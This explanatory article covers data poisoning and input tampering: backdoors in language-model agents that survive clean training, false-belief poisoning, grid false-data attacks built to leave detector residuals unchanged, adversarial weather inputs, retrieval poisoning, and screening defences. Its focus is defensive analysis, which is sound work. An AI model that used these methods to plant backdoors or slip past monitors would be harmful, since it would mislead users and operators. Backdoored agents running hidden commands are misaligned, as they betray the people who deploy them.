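Anthropic cautioned that the 250-document result concerned a low-stakes behaviour, and that nobody knew whether it would hold for harmful behaviours or for models above 13 billion parameters. Experiments from 2026 have begun to answer the first question, and suggest that the number of documents needed depends heavily on what the model has to learn.

*SilentCall* (2026) examines backdoors that make an AI agent, a model that can operate other software, use one of its tools without the user's knowledge. The paper reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters and counts a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90 per cent of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. It showed no steady trend as the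 percentage of poisoned examples rose, so the count mattered here too, but the count needed was more than ten times the number that had been enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages.

Planting a backdoor through pretraining is harder, because it has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that carry out commands on a computer. This later training used example answers, people's preferences, and tasks with automatic marking. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command.

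The backdoor survived. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model produced the command for 92.7 per cent of requests, the middle one for 51.9 per cent and the smallest for 13.1 per cent. With a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in the material the agent reads, the figures were 10.5, 4.0 and 2.1 per cent. These percentages count a request if any of 32 attempts produced the command. On a single attempt, the largest model's rate with the natural trigger falls from 92.7 to 50.9 per cent, which is still far too high for anyone who runs such an agent.

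The clean training did not weaken the backdoor here, although it had in the simulated safety training. With the natural trigger, the largest model produced the command for 30.2 per cent of requests after pretraining and 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning on example answers. Hu and colleagues attribute the lower rate after pretraining to format, since the model had not yet learned to respond as an agent. Testing a model before fine-tuning can therefore miss most of the danger.

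However, the 0.1 per cent share was a very large dose, about 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, the command never appeared at any of the sizes tested. With 2,500, it appeared for at most 1.4 per cent of requests, again counting 32 attempts at each. The paper correctly presents this last figure as evidence that the backdoor persists, but on a single attempt the command would appear in fewer than one case in a thousand.

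These low-dose runs can't show whether such behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, a model with 1.7 billion parameters gave the command for 20.8 per cent of requests, while one with 4 billion parameters and more clean data gave it for only 0.8 per cent. The gap is consistent with dilution, but chance could explain a good part of it. The team ran each of these tests only once, and three runs of the 4-billion model at the full dose ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 per cent.

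All three main models were trained on the same amount of poisoned data, and the larger ones learned more from it. If this trend continues, it could take fewer poisoned documents to affect models well beyond 4 billion parameters than these tests suggest. Neither this study nor the one with 250 documents included a model near the size of the leading commercial ones.

### False beliefs and general decline

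Clean data offers more protection against a changed belief because it usually contains the true version of the fact. The true statements then work against the false ones, much as the rest of the spam worked against the invoice attack.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, measured this harm with 52 well-known facts, such as the capital of France. They further pretrained Qwen2.5 models on true and false statements about these facts, then checked which answer each model preferred. When 10 per cent of the statements were false, the models chose the false answer in 5 to 9 per cent of cases. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half the statements were false, and to over 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were. The models often switched abruptly from the right answer to the wrong one, and rarely became unsure.

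In this experiment, the share that matters is the proportion of false statements among those about one fact, not across the whole training set. Ten thousand web pages may agree on the capital of France, while only three mention a small company's safety record, so a handful of false pages about that record would be the majority. The experiment doesn't conclusively show that the ratio matters rather than the number, because Churina and colleagues kept the length of training fixed, so a higher percentage of false statements also meant more of them. In the same experiment, concrete, widely known facts shifted more than specialised ones.

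Repeating false claims in more training documents has a diminishing effect. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents that asserted 40 false facts. The model accepted 8 per cent of them with one document per fact, 28 per cent with 100, and 32 per cent with 500.

For a model that gets worse at everything, the percentage is the right measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a known share of the pretraining data and measured perplexity on clean text with no trigger in it. Compared with a clean model trained in the same way, the relative increase followed a power law:

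increase in perplexity ≈ C × (share of poison)^a

The values of C and a changed with model size and training length. If a is 2, as standard theory predicts, cutting the share of poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to a ten-thousandth. If a is 0.5, the damage still falls to a tenth, so adding clean data helps in either case. Halder and colleagues had to use larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies do, because smaller shares would have had a barely measurable effect.

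### From a count to a risk estimate

An assessor can start by asking how many documents one outsider could get into the data. Graf and colleagues estimated a success rate for web comments at which an attacker would need 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents, and about 38 million to place 50,000. That many attempts would be hard to hide, which gives some reassurance about harmful agent behaviour, at least by this route and at the doses tested so far.

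Filtering has to meet a different standard for each kind of harm. Suppose an attacker plants 25,000 documents and a filter removes 99 per cent of them. The general decline in the model's performance would be a small fraction of what it would have been without the filter, but the remaining 250 documents could still be enough for a simple backdoor. The filter would have to catch more than 99.6 per cent to leave fewer than 100, the number that failed to produce a backdoor in any of the models tested.

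The percentage still matters for finding the poisoned documents. If all the documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's training set were as long as the poisoned ones, the set would contain about 155 million. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing even one of the 250 poisoned documents, and would have to read nearly 1.9 million to have a 95 per cent chance.

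## Checking live data feeds

When a sound model gives wrong answers because a live feed is false, retraining the model or searching its training set does not help. The operator has to check the incoming data, often within seconds, and can usually compare it only with other incoming data. Such comparisons detect faults from broken instruments well, but are less effective at detecting false data from someone who knows how the operator checks it.

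### Three meters that agree

Engineers have studied this problem most closely in electricity grids. A control centre can't measure everything it needs to know about a grid, so it collects meter readings and calculates the rest. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, start from the usual simplified model:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m readings, x the list of n unknown quantities and e the measurement errors. H is a table of numbers that gives what each meter would read, without errors, for any value of x. It depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. There are normally more meters than unknowns, so the readings overlap, and the control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that fits them best:

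x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to the more accurate meters. The centre then subtracts the readings this estimate implies from the actual readings to get the residual, z − Hx̂. If the residual's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a threshold, the centre concludes that at least one reading is bad.

In the simplest case, three equally accurate meters measure the same quantity. H is a column of three ones, and the estimate is the ordinary mean. Suppose the meters read 10.0, 10.1 and 9.9, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.30 would give a false alarm in about one check in a hundred.

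| Change | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Length | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.0 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.14 | No |
| 2 added to the first meter | 12.0, 10.1, 9.9 | 10.67 | 1.33, −0.57, −0.77 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 2 added to the first and second | 12.0, 12.1, 9.9 | 11.33 | 0.67, 0.77, −1.43 | 1.76 | Yes |
| 2 added to all of them | 12.0, 12.1, 11.9 | 12.0 | 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.14 | No |

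When the attacker alters one meter, the alarm sounds and that meter has the largest residual. An early remedy was to discard the reading with the largest residual and calculate again, which works here. When the attacker alters two meters, the alarm still sounds, but the unaltered meter has the largest residual. A program that discards its reading is left with 12.0 and 12.1, which agree closely but are both wrong. Engineers had met this problem with related faults and developed better ways to pick out the bad readings. But as Liu and colleagues point out, those methods all rely on the same alarm to detect that something is wrong. They therefore don't help when the attacker adds 2 to every meter's reading, because the alarm doesn't sound.

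The same thing can happen in a grid of any size. Suppose the attacker adds a list of changes a to the readings, and a = Hc for some list of numbers c. These are exactly the changes that the meters would show if the true state had moved by c. The new estimate is therefore x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what it was before. In the example, c is 2. The control centre's estimate is wrong by whatever amount the attacker chose, and the alarm is no more likely to sound than on an ordinary day.

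An attacker doesn't have to control every meter, because each reading usually depends on only a few of the unknown quantities. In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, shifting one quantity by a chosen amount took 10 meters in most cases. With m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find a change that leaves the residual unchanged. With fewer, whether such a change exists depends on which meters the attacker controls.

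Liu and colleagues acknowledged several obstacles to the attack. The attacker has to know H, which power companies guard and which changes whenever a line goes out of service. Many of the meters are in locked substations, and an experienced operator may notice that the estimate makes no sense. Their analysis also used a simplified, linear model of the grid, which is less accurate for large systems. Later work makes some of these limits less reassuring. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) considers attackers who try to learn H from the measurements themselves. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, show that residual tests can also fail in the nonlinear model, as long as the false readings describe a physically possible state of the grid.

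Securing one of the three meters makes an attack on the others detectable. An undetectable attack has to add the same amount to all three readings, so if one reading can't be changed, any change to the others leaves a residual. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) applies this idea to whole grids and looks for the smallest set of meters to secure so that no undetectable attack can alter the most important quantities.

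Agreement among sources proves little unless the sources are independent, meaning that whoever alters one can't easily alter the rest. Three meters that report through the same radio link therefore count as one source.

### Small errors in weather observations

Even when a check can detect an attack, the attacker can still make changes too small to trigger the alarm. An attacker who controls only the first of the three meters could add about 0.33 to its reading without triggering the alarm, which would move the mean by 0.11. Liu and colleagues call attacks that exploit this tolerance generalised false data injection. An error this small may not matter, but some models turn small differences in input into large differences in output.

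In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a weather forecasting model from Google. GenCast takes two recent states of the atmosphere, each made up of more than 5 million values on a global grid, and predicts the state 12 hours ahead. It then uses that prediction to produce the next one. The researchers added calculated noise to the input to try to make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain two days ahead in 100 densely populated places.

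They limited the noise relative to the background error, which is the gap between the last short-range forecast and the state forecasters settle on once they have new observations. The attack could increase the noise by at most 0.25 per cent of that error's standard deviation. On average, about 0.08 per cent was enough to produce a false forecast of extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05 per cent was enough for rain. At the full 0.25 per cent, the attack raised the forecast wind speed by 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6 °C and the rainfall over 12 hours by 221 millimetres.

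The attack could also hide real events. When the team altered the observations from two and a half days before Hurricane Katrina peaked in 2005, the forecast track no longer led to New Orleans. Similar changes removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from a forecast for South Asia and the 2006 heat wave from one for Europe. The heat wave attack overshot, producing forecast temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea, which a human forecaster would surely have questioned.

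A statistical test for excess noise would have detected only about 3 per cent of the wind and heat attacks and 0.2 per cent of the rain attacks, even if the defender had known the natural noise exactly, which is unrealistic. The same test did detect two cruder attack methods more than 95 per cent of the time in five cases out of six.

The paper's summary says the attack changes less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, comparable to tampering with a single satellite. This is easy to misread, because the experiments limited the size of the noise but let the attack spread it over the whole grid. They also altered the finished grid rather than the raw observations, which forecasters combine with data from many other sources to produce the grid. A real attacker would have to get the right pattern through that process and keep doing so as new forecasts replaced old ones. The attacker would also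 need the model's parameters, which are public for many leading weather models. Without them, even 1,000 trial forecasts at 12-hour intervals would take about 500 days.

*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that small changes, confined to part of the map and a few input variables, could steer an AI forecast towards a chosen result. Both studies are simulations. Imgrund and colleagues nevertheless argue that weather services should delay large-scale use of such models unless they can fully trust their data sources. A weather service could instead run a conventional physics-based forecast alongside the AI model. If it ran this check only when the AI model predicted something extreme, it would never check a forecast from which an attacker had removed a storm. A disagreement between the two forecasts wouldn't prove an attack, because AI models sometimes predict extreme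 weather earlier than physics-based models do.

### A thermometer at a Paris airport

The best-documented recent case of suspected tampering with a real feed involved temperature readings at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 6 April 2026, the reading jumped by about four degrees to 22 °C and then fell back. On 15 April, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, it peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, dropped to 16.9 °C, and then rose to 21.9 °C within 12 minutes. Both spikes set the station's high for the day, which Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, used to settle its bets on the weather in Paris.

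Bets for the two days totaled nearly $1.4 million. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winnings of $14,000 on the first day and $20,000 on the second. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with a data processing system. It told DL News that it relied on physical findings about one instrument as well as the sensor data. People on a weather forum speculated about a battery-powered hairdryer, but the reports from that April do not confirm a cause or name a culprit.

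Outsiders spotted the problem quickly. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather-risk company and had set up alerts for sudden changes, is quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* describing the second spike as "an isolated jump, at one single station, early in the evening". He also noticed that humidity plunged at about the same time. Heating the air around an instrument lowers its relative humidity, so the drop fits a heat source near the sensor better than an altered database entry. A natural gust of warm, dry air would look similar, but it would probably have reached nearby stations too.

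A simple range check would have passed both readings, since 22 °C is an ordinary temperature for Paris in April. A limit on how fast the temperature can change, or a comparison with neighbouring stations, would have flagged them within minutes. On 19 April Polymarket switched to the station at Le Bourget, another Paris airport, but a cheater would still need access to only one thermometer. Settling the bets on the median reading from several stations would have made cheating much harder.

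Pilots and airport staff use the same readings to calculate take-off distances and to decide whether a plane needs frost treatment. The bettors may have cared only about the money, but tampering with a shared feed can also harm its other users.

### Retrieved documents

A chatbot that looks up documents depends on them much as a control centre depends on its meters. Its search component, the retriever, converts the question and every stored document into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects. It then picks the few documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. To change an answer, an attacker must get a document into that selection, and the document must lead the model to the wrong conclusion.

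In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five texts for each question they wanted to corrupt, in databases of millions of genuine texts. The chatbot gave the chosen false answer about 90 per cent of the time. With a database of 2,681,468 genuine texts the rate was 97 per cent, although the attacker could not read the database or query the retriever or the language model. Five texts are about 0.0002 per cent of that database, but the model receives only the documents the retriever selects. If the retriever selects five documents and the attacker wrote all of them, the model has no genuine evidence to use.

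The attacker had to pick the questions in advance, and the tested models, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are now old. Later attacks have relaxed the first limit. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes planted texts that read like ordinary background knowledge, so they may also affect related questions the attacker didn't pick. *InceptionRAG* (2026) assumes attackers will normally face filters and measures how many successful attacks still work with a filter in place.

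The defences have improved too. Zou and colleagues found that neither paraphrasing nor checking for high perplexity was enough. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) presents defences that work earlier, during the search, and counts an attack as successful if the search returns even one planted document. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences, combinations of defences worked better than single ones but still left some risk.

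It is hard to tell whether a defence works. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran each question four times, with and without planted passages and with and without the defence. On 100 questions with one planted passage each, the answers contained the attacker's false claim 60 times without any defence. With TrustRAG, which filters the retrieved passages and tries to resolve conflicts between them, the count was again 60, because the claim disappeared from 20 answers but appeared in 20 others.

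Dahal and Xiong read those 40 pairs of answers and found that 14 of the 20 new appearances mentioned the false claim in order to question or reject it. They then had a language model judge which answers endorsed the claim. It labelled 35 answers as endorsements without a defence and 11 with TrustRAG, and roughly ten in each group as uncertain. An operator who only searched the answers for the false claim would have rejected a useful defence.

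The easiest defence to apply, an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, made the results worse, raising the number of endorsements from 35 to 61 on these questions and from 42 to 55 on a second set.

A detector based on retrieval scores, which measure how closely each passage matches the question, gave the result one would expect from the three meters. It intercepted 59 of 60 answers containing the false claim when one of the five retrieved passages was planted, but none when all five were. This is probably because a single planted passage stands out from the four genuine ones, whereas when all five are planted there are no genuine passages to compare them with.

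Checking each document by itself doesn't always help either. Dahal and Xiong also tested planted passages that mislead only when combined with genuine ones. Suppose a genuine leaflet gives the dose of a medicine as one tablet, and a planted notice states that the tablets now come at half strength. The notice doesn't give a dose, but a model given both documents may recommend two tablets.

### The Pravda network

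The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to Hershkovitz, it places manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may collect it for training or a chatbot may retrieve it. The trade publication ExecutiveGov cites a study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* describing a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. ExecutiveGov also reports that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found popular chatbots citing websites associated with the network.

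A citation shows that the material reached the chatbot, but not how or why. The chatbot may have learned to favour the network's claims in training, or it may have searched for a subject hardly anyone else had written about. If a false story about a small town appears on 20 Pravda pages and no newspaper has denied it, a retriever that looks for the closest match will return Pravda pages, even if nobody targeted the chatbot. A citation can also be harmless if the answer names the page as an example of propaganda.

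An operator can test these explanations, which call for different remedies, on their own system. Asking the same question with search turned off shows whether the false claim comes from the retrieved pages or from the model itself. Comparing subjects that have plenty of reliable coverage with subjects that have almost none shows how much of the problem comes from a lack of other sources. If the claims appear only where coverage is thin, blocking the network's addresses would remove the false answer but leave the chatbot without another one. The operator would then need to add better sources or let the chatbot say that it found none. Blocking also needs constant work, because new websites are cheap to set up.

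### What to check before the model uses the data

The operator should first check whether the feeds are independent, because most of the other checks depend on it. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of corrupting any given feed, and a system acts only when two feeds agree. If the feeds are independent, the chance of corrupting both is one in a hundred. If they come from the same supplier, it may still be one in ten. The operator should therefore trace each feed to its origin and find out who owns and maintains the instrument and what network it uses. Ten news sites that rewrite one agency report should count as a single source, and so should several retrieved pages with the same author.

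How the system combines its sources also matters. When the attacker adds 2 to the reading from one of the three meters, the mean rises from 10.0 to 10.67, but the median, the middle value, rises only to 10.1. With five independent sources, the median stays within the range of the genuine readings even if two are false, but it may not if three are.

Plausibility limits take little effort to apply, and the Paris readings show why a system needs several kinds. It can check whether a value is possible, whether it has changed too fast, and whether it fits related measurements and nearby instruments. Tight limits cause false alarms. A station that reports every six minutes sends 240 readings a day, so if one correct reading in a thousand breaks a limit, the station will give a false alarm about every four days. A hundred stations would give 24 a day, and staff would soon stop looking at them. Raising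 an alarm only when a reading breaks two limits at once, such as the rate of change and the comparison with neighbours, would remove most of these. An attacker who knows the limits can still stay inside them by shifting readings slowly over weeks.

Waiting before using new data gives other people time to notice errors. The second Paris spike was over within about an hour, and weather enthusiasts had reported the first one the same evening. A betting site could easily wait a day for the weather service to confirm the figure. For retrieved documents, the operator can hold back new pages from unknown sources for a few days while admitting those from established sources at once. This suits a medical reference tool better than a news service. A system that can't wait, such as one used by an aircraft about to take off, needs more independent sources instead.

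Signing readings protects data on its way from the instrument to the model. The instrument uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each reading, its time and a running number. If someone changes the reading in transit, the code no longer matches, and the running number reveals an old reading that someone has sent again. Signing the readings from a few well-chosen meters, and locking the meters themselves away, would provide the tamper-proof reference needed to defeat an attack of the form a = Hc. But a signature doesn't show that the reading was true when the instrument took it. A thermometer next to a hairdryer would still attach a valid signature to a misleading reading of 22 °C. Similarly, a publisher's signature on a document proves who issued it, but not that its content is right.

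Finally, the operator has to decide in advance what the system will do when a feed seems unreliable. It might use the last trusted value for a limited time, switch to another source, move to a cautious setting or hand the decision to a person. A chatbot might decline to answer. Hershkovitz recommends that organisations assume some poisoning will succeed and prepare procedures for working under uncertainty. The fallback has to be tolerable for more than a few minutes, because an attacker can trigger it on purpose by sending obviously false data. If the fallback shuts down a factory, the attacker can cause a shutdown without having to make the false data plausible.

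The system should flag doubtful readings and store them rather than delete them. Investigators will want to see them later, and some may turn out to be genuine records of an event that nobody can measure again. But flagged readings have to stay out of the retraining data until somebody has cleared them. Otherwise a false reading that would have caused one wrong answer becomes part of what the model learns, as the abuse sent to the chatbot Tay did.

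## Screening data and models before deployment

Controls on sources let some corrupted material through, so the operator also has to screen the data before training and the finished model before deployment. Any screen depends on an assumption about how corrupted data or models differ from clean ones. If the assumption is right, the poison can be easy to find. But screening misses poison that resembles good data and backdoors that nobody triggers during testing.

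### Filters for unusual examples

An outlier filter describes each example with a few numbers, such as its length or perplexity, and removes the examples furthest from the typical values. A word-frequency filter, for instance, compares how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset and in a reference dataset, then removes examples containing words with an extreme ratio. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such filter, tried on a dataset with the trigger word "BadMagick", removed every poisoned example and no others. A language model acting as judge also found all the poisoned examples, but it flagged 6 per cent of the other examples too, because they were objectionable for different reasons.

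The invoice attack would probably get past such a filter, because the added messages are ordinary junk mail and "invoice" is an ordinary word. Comparing the messages with last month's mail might show the sudden rise in invoices, but a genuine wave of invoice scams would cause the same rise.

Poisoned data can also change what the filter treats as typical. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which outlier filters became much less effective without a trusted dataset to learn from.

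### Spectral signatures

A trigger may be a single altered pixel, which makes almost no difference to an image as a whole. It makes a large difference to a model that has learned to rely on it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, therefore look for poison in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network calculates for each example. Their method has six steps:

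1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the examples with one label and record the representation R(x) of each.
3. Subtract the average representation R̄ from each of them.
4. Find v, the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)², which measures how far it lies from the average along v.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat this for every label, and train a new model on the rest.

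Suppose one label has 95 clean images and 5 poisoned ones. Along some direction, the clean images spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while the poisoned ones lie near 8. The average is then 0.4. An image's score is its squared distance from that average, so a poisoned image scores about 7.6², or 58, and a clean one rarely scores above 10. The method finds this direction because the poisoned images raise the variance along it from 1 to about 4. If they lay near 2, the variance would rise only to about 1.2, so the method might well choose another direction. Even along the right direction, five or six clean images would score as high as the poisoned ones.

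In tests on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small images for each of ten labels, 250 poisoned images were enough to make a model misclassify about 90 per cent of test images that carried the trigger. Removing the images with high scores and retraining brought the error rate on the triggered test images to within 1 per cent of a clean model's. The same technique didn't work when applied directly to the pixels.

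The defender has to set an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes one and a half times that many examples from every label. With a limit of 250, it would discard 3,750 images. At least 3,500 of these, or 7 per cent of the whole dataset, would be clean.

Tran and colleagues also prove that the method separates the groups if

(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ² ÷ ε

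where ε is the poisoned share of the examples with that label and σ limits the spread within each group. At 5 per cent poison the distance has to be about 11 standard deviations, and at 250 examples in 10 million it has to be about 490. The method can succeed at shorter distances, as in the example above, but the formula shows why rare poison is harder to find. Pretraining text has no labels either, so a developer would have to group it in some other way first.

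An attacker can also make the poisoned examples resemble the clean ones inside the model. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signature method on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned without a visible trigger or a wrong label. The defender knew which class to search and flagged 135 images. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned ones, but in most tests the method caught none. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) re-examines the method for models that write programs and reports attacks that always succeeded, even with 1 per cent of the data poisoned.

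### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues also use a late layer, but they look for groups instead of extreme scores. A model may label one image "speed limit" because it shows a speed-limit sign and another because it shows a stop sign with a certain sticker. The layer's outputs, called activations, should differ between the two images. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, collects the activations for each class, compresses them to a few numbers per example, and uses k-means, a standard procedure, to divide them into two clusters.

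K-means always returns two clusters, even if all the data is clean, so the defender still has to judge whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues suggest several ways:

- **Relative size.** In their tests, clean classes split into roughly equal halves, while poison formed a smaller cluster of its own.
- **Fit.** A measure called the silhouette score shows how well two clusters describe the data. A score above about 0.10 to 0.15 suggested poison.
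- **Retraining.** The defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and has it classify that cluster. If it now calls most of the "speed limits" stop signs, their labels were probably wrong.

The defender can then view the suspect cluster as a sheet of thumbnails. If they all show stop signs with stickers but carry the label "speed limit", the defender can quickly confirm that the cluster is poisoned.

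Poison was in a separate cluster from clean data more than 99 per cent of the time in these experiments, but the method works less well when the trigger is subtle. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel. The retraining test depends on wrong labels, so correctly labelled poison such as the invoice messages would pass it.

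### 250 poisoned documents in 10 million

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. If 250 documents in a dataset of 10 million are poisoned, a detector that catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean ones will flag about 248 poisoned documents and about 10,000 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
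| Poisoned | about 248 | 2 or 3 | 250 |
| Clean | about 10,000 | about 9,989,750 | 9,999,750 |

The chance that a flagged document is poisoned is

(0.99 × 250) ÷ (0.99 × 250 + 0.001 × 9,999,750) ≈ 0.024

or about one in 41. At two minutes per document, reading everything flagged would take about 340 hours, more than eight weeks of full-time work. For the 155 million documents behind the 13-billion-parameter model described earlier, the false alarms alone would take one person over two and a half years. The readers would also make mistakes. If they recognised nine poisoned documents in ten, they would put about 25 back into the dataset, ten times as many as the detector had missed.

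A developer with plenty of text can delete every flagged document unread and lose only 0.1 per cent of the data. But the deleted documents may be mostly unusual material that is hard to replace, such as text in minority languages or reports of rare diseases. The developer can instead run a second detector on the flagged documents. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 255 documents would remain, 245 of them poisoned, few enough to read in a day. In practice, two detectors that rely on the same signs tend to make the same mistakes.

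Two or three missed documents are unlikely to create a backdoor, since even 100 failed to do so in the pretraining experiments. They could matter more if the dataset has few other documents on the same subject. When a chatbot searches a document store for answers, one false document in the store can be enough to produce a false answer.

A detector that catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents would miss an average of two or three in an attack that uses 250, but it could miss far more in a particular attack. The documents in one attack usually resemble one another, so a detector that misses one may miss them all. If it caught every document in 99 attacks and none in the hundredth, its average would be the same, but all 250 documents from the hundredth attack would remain in the data. The 99 per cent figure also comes from tests on known attacks, and an attacker who can obtain the detector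 can keep rewriting the poisoned documents until they pass.

### Poison with no visible sign

Some poisoned data looks harmless even to a reader who knows about the attack. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. For example, a model trained on number sequences from a model with a preference for owls picked up the same preference. The effect nearly disappeared when the two models came from different families, so it seemed to pose little danger to anyone who buys data from a stranger.

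Phantom Transfer removes much of that reassurance. Draganov and colleagues instructed a model to admire a certain person, country or religion and to answer everyday questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that a keyword list or a judging model flagged for any trace of the subject. A typical surviving answer converts 15 °C to "59°". Models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference, even when they came from a different family than the model that wrote the answers.

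The team then gave the defender more help than a real defender would have. One model judged the data with a full description of the attack and its target, and another reworded every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for a favourite, such as its favourite religion. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | Poisoned answers the informed judge caught | Named after random removal of 10% | Named after the judge's removals | Named after rewording |
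|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

One answer the judge did catch, in the set favouring the United Kingdom, listed "bin liners" among things people forget for a party. Rewording changed the phrase to "trash bags". Such clues are rare in the data, and removing them made little difference. The word-frequency filter did little better than chance, flagging 4 to 5 per cent of the poisoned answers and 3.6 per cent of the clean data.

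The detection rates are low partly because the team had already used the same judging model to remove whatever poisoned data it could recognise. A real attacker could do this too. Spectral signatures and activation clustering also failed, but the team did not test them quite as originally designed. It applied them to representations from a separate, general-purpose model, whereas Tran and colleagues rely on the poisoned model to amplify the signal. Every answer in these datasets was also poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from, much as when an attacker alters all three meters.

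The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number: 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A few hundred web comments could not achieve this, so the threat comes from whoever supplies a large part of a fine-tuning set, or from the model that generates it. The team tested preferences, not dangerous actions, and didn't formally test whether human readers could spot the poison. The team also doesn't know which features of the text carry the preference, so nobody can yet build a filter for them.

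### Why test scores miss rare errors

A finished model usually has to pass a test on examples it did not see in training, but its average score can hide a rare error, as with the invoice filter. If one input in a million contains a trigger, a random test set of 10,000 has a 1 per cent chance of including even one, and that one would lower the score by at most 0.01 percentage points. Tran and colleagues' poisoned models scored 92 to 93 per cent on ordinary images, the same as clean ones. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* warns that some attacks could lead a developer to prefer the poisoned model.

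The same problem affects medicine, where errors can occur without a trigger. In January 2025, Alber and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine* on false medical claims in training data. NYU Langone, the team's medical centre, describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a public dataset for training language models. The researchers, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, say they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which a language model wrote for $5.

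According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. A rise this small would be hard to detect even with such prompts. If harmful answers rose from 10 to 10.5 per cent of the total, a tester would need nearly 60,000 answers from each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

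As a remedy, the team checked the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A claim with no matching link is suspect. The check can catch false claims from poisoned data or ordinary hallucination, but it can also flag true claims too new to be in the database. The review reports that the check found 91.9 per cent of harmful content, and that 81.3 per cent of what it flagged was harmful.

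The second figure depends on how much of the tested material was harmful. If half was, the check must have flagged about 21 per cent of harmless passages. In use, perhaps one answer in a hundred is harmful, so at that rate only about one flagged answer in 24 would be harmful. The check may still be worthwhile if it merely sends flagged answers to a pharmacist, but it would be a nuisance if it blocked them.

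*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a paper on overseeing clinical AI, concludes from this kind of result that benchmark scores can't be the main evidence of safety. It recommends testing models with deliberate misinformation and checking their answers against medical databases.

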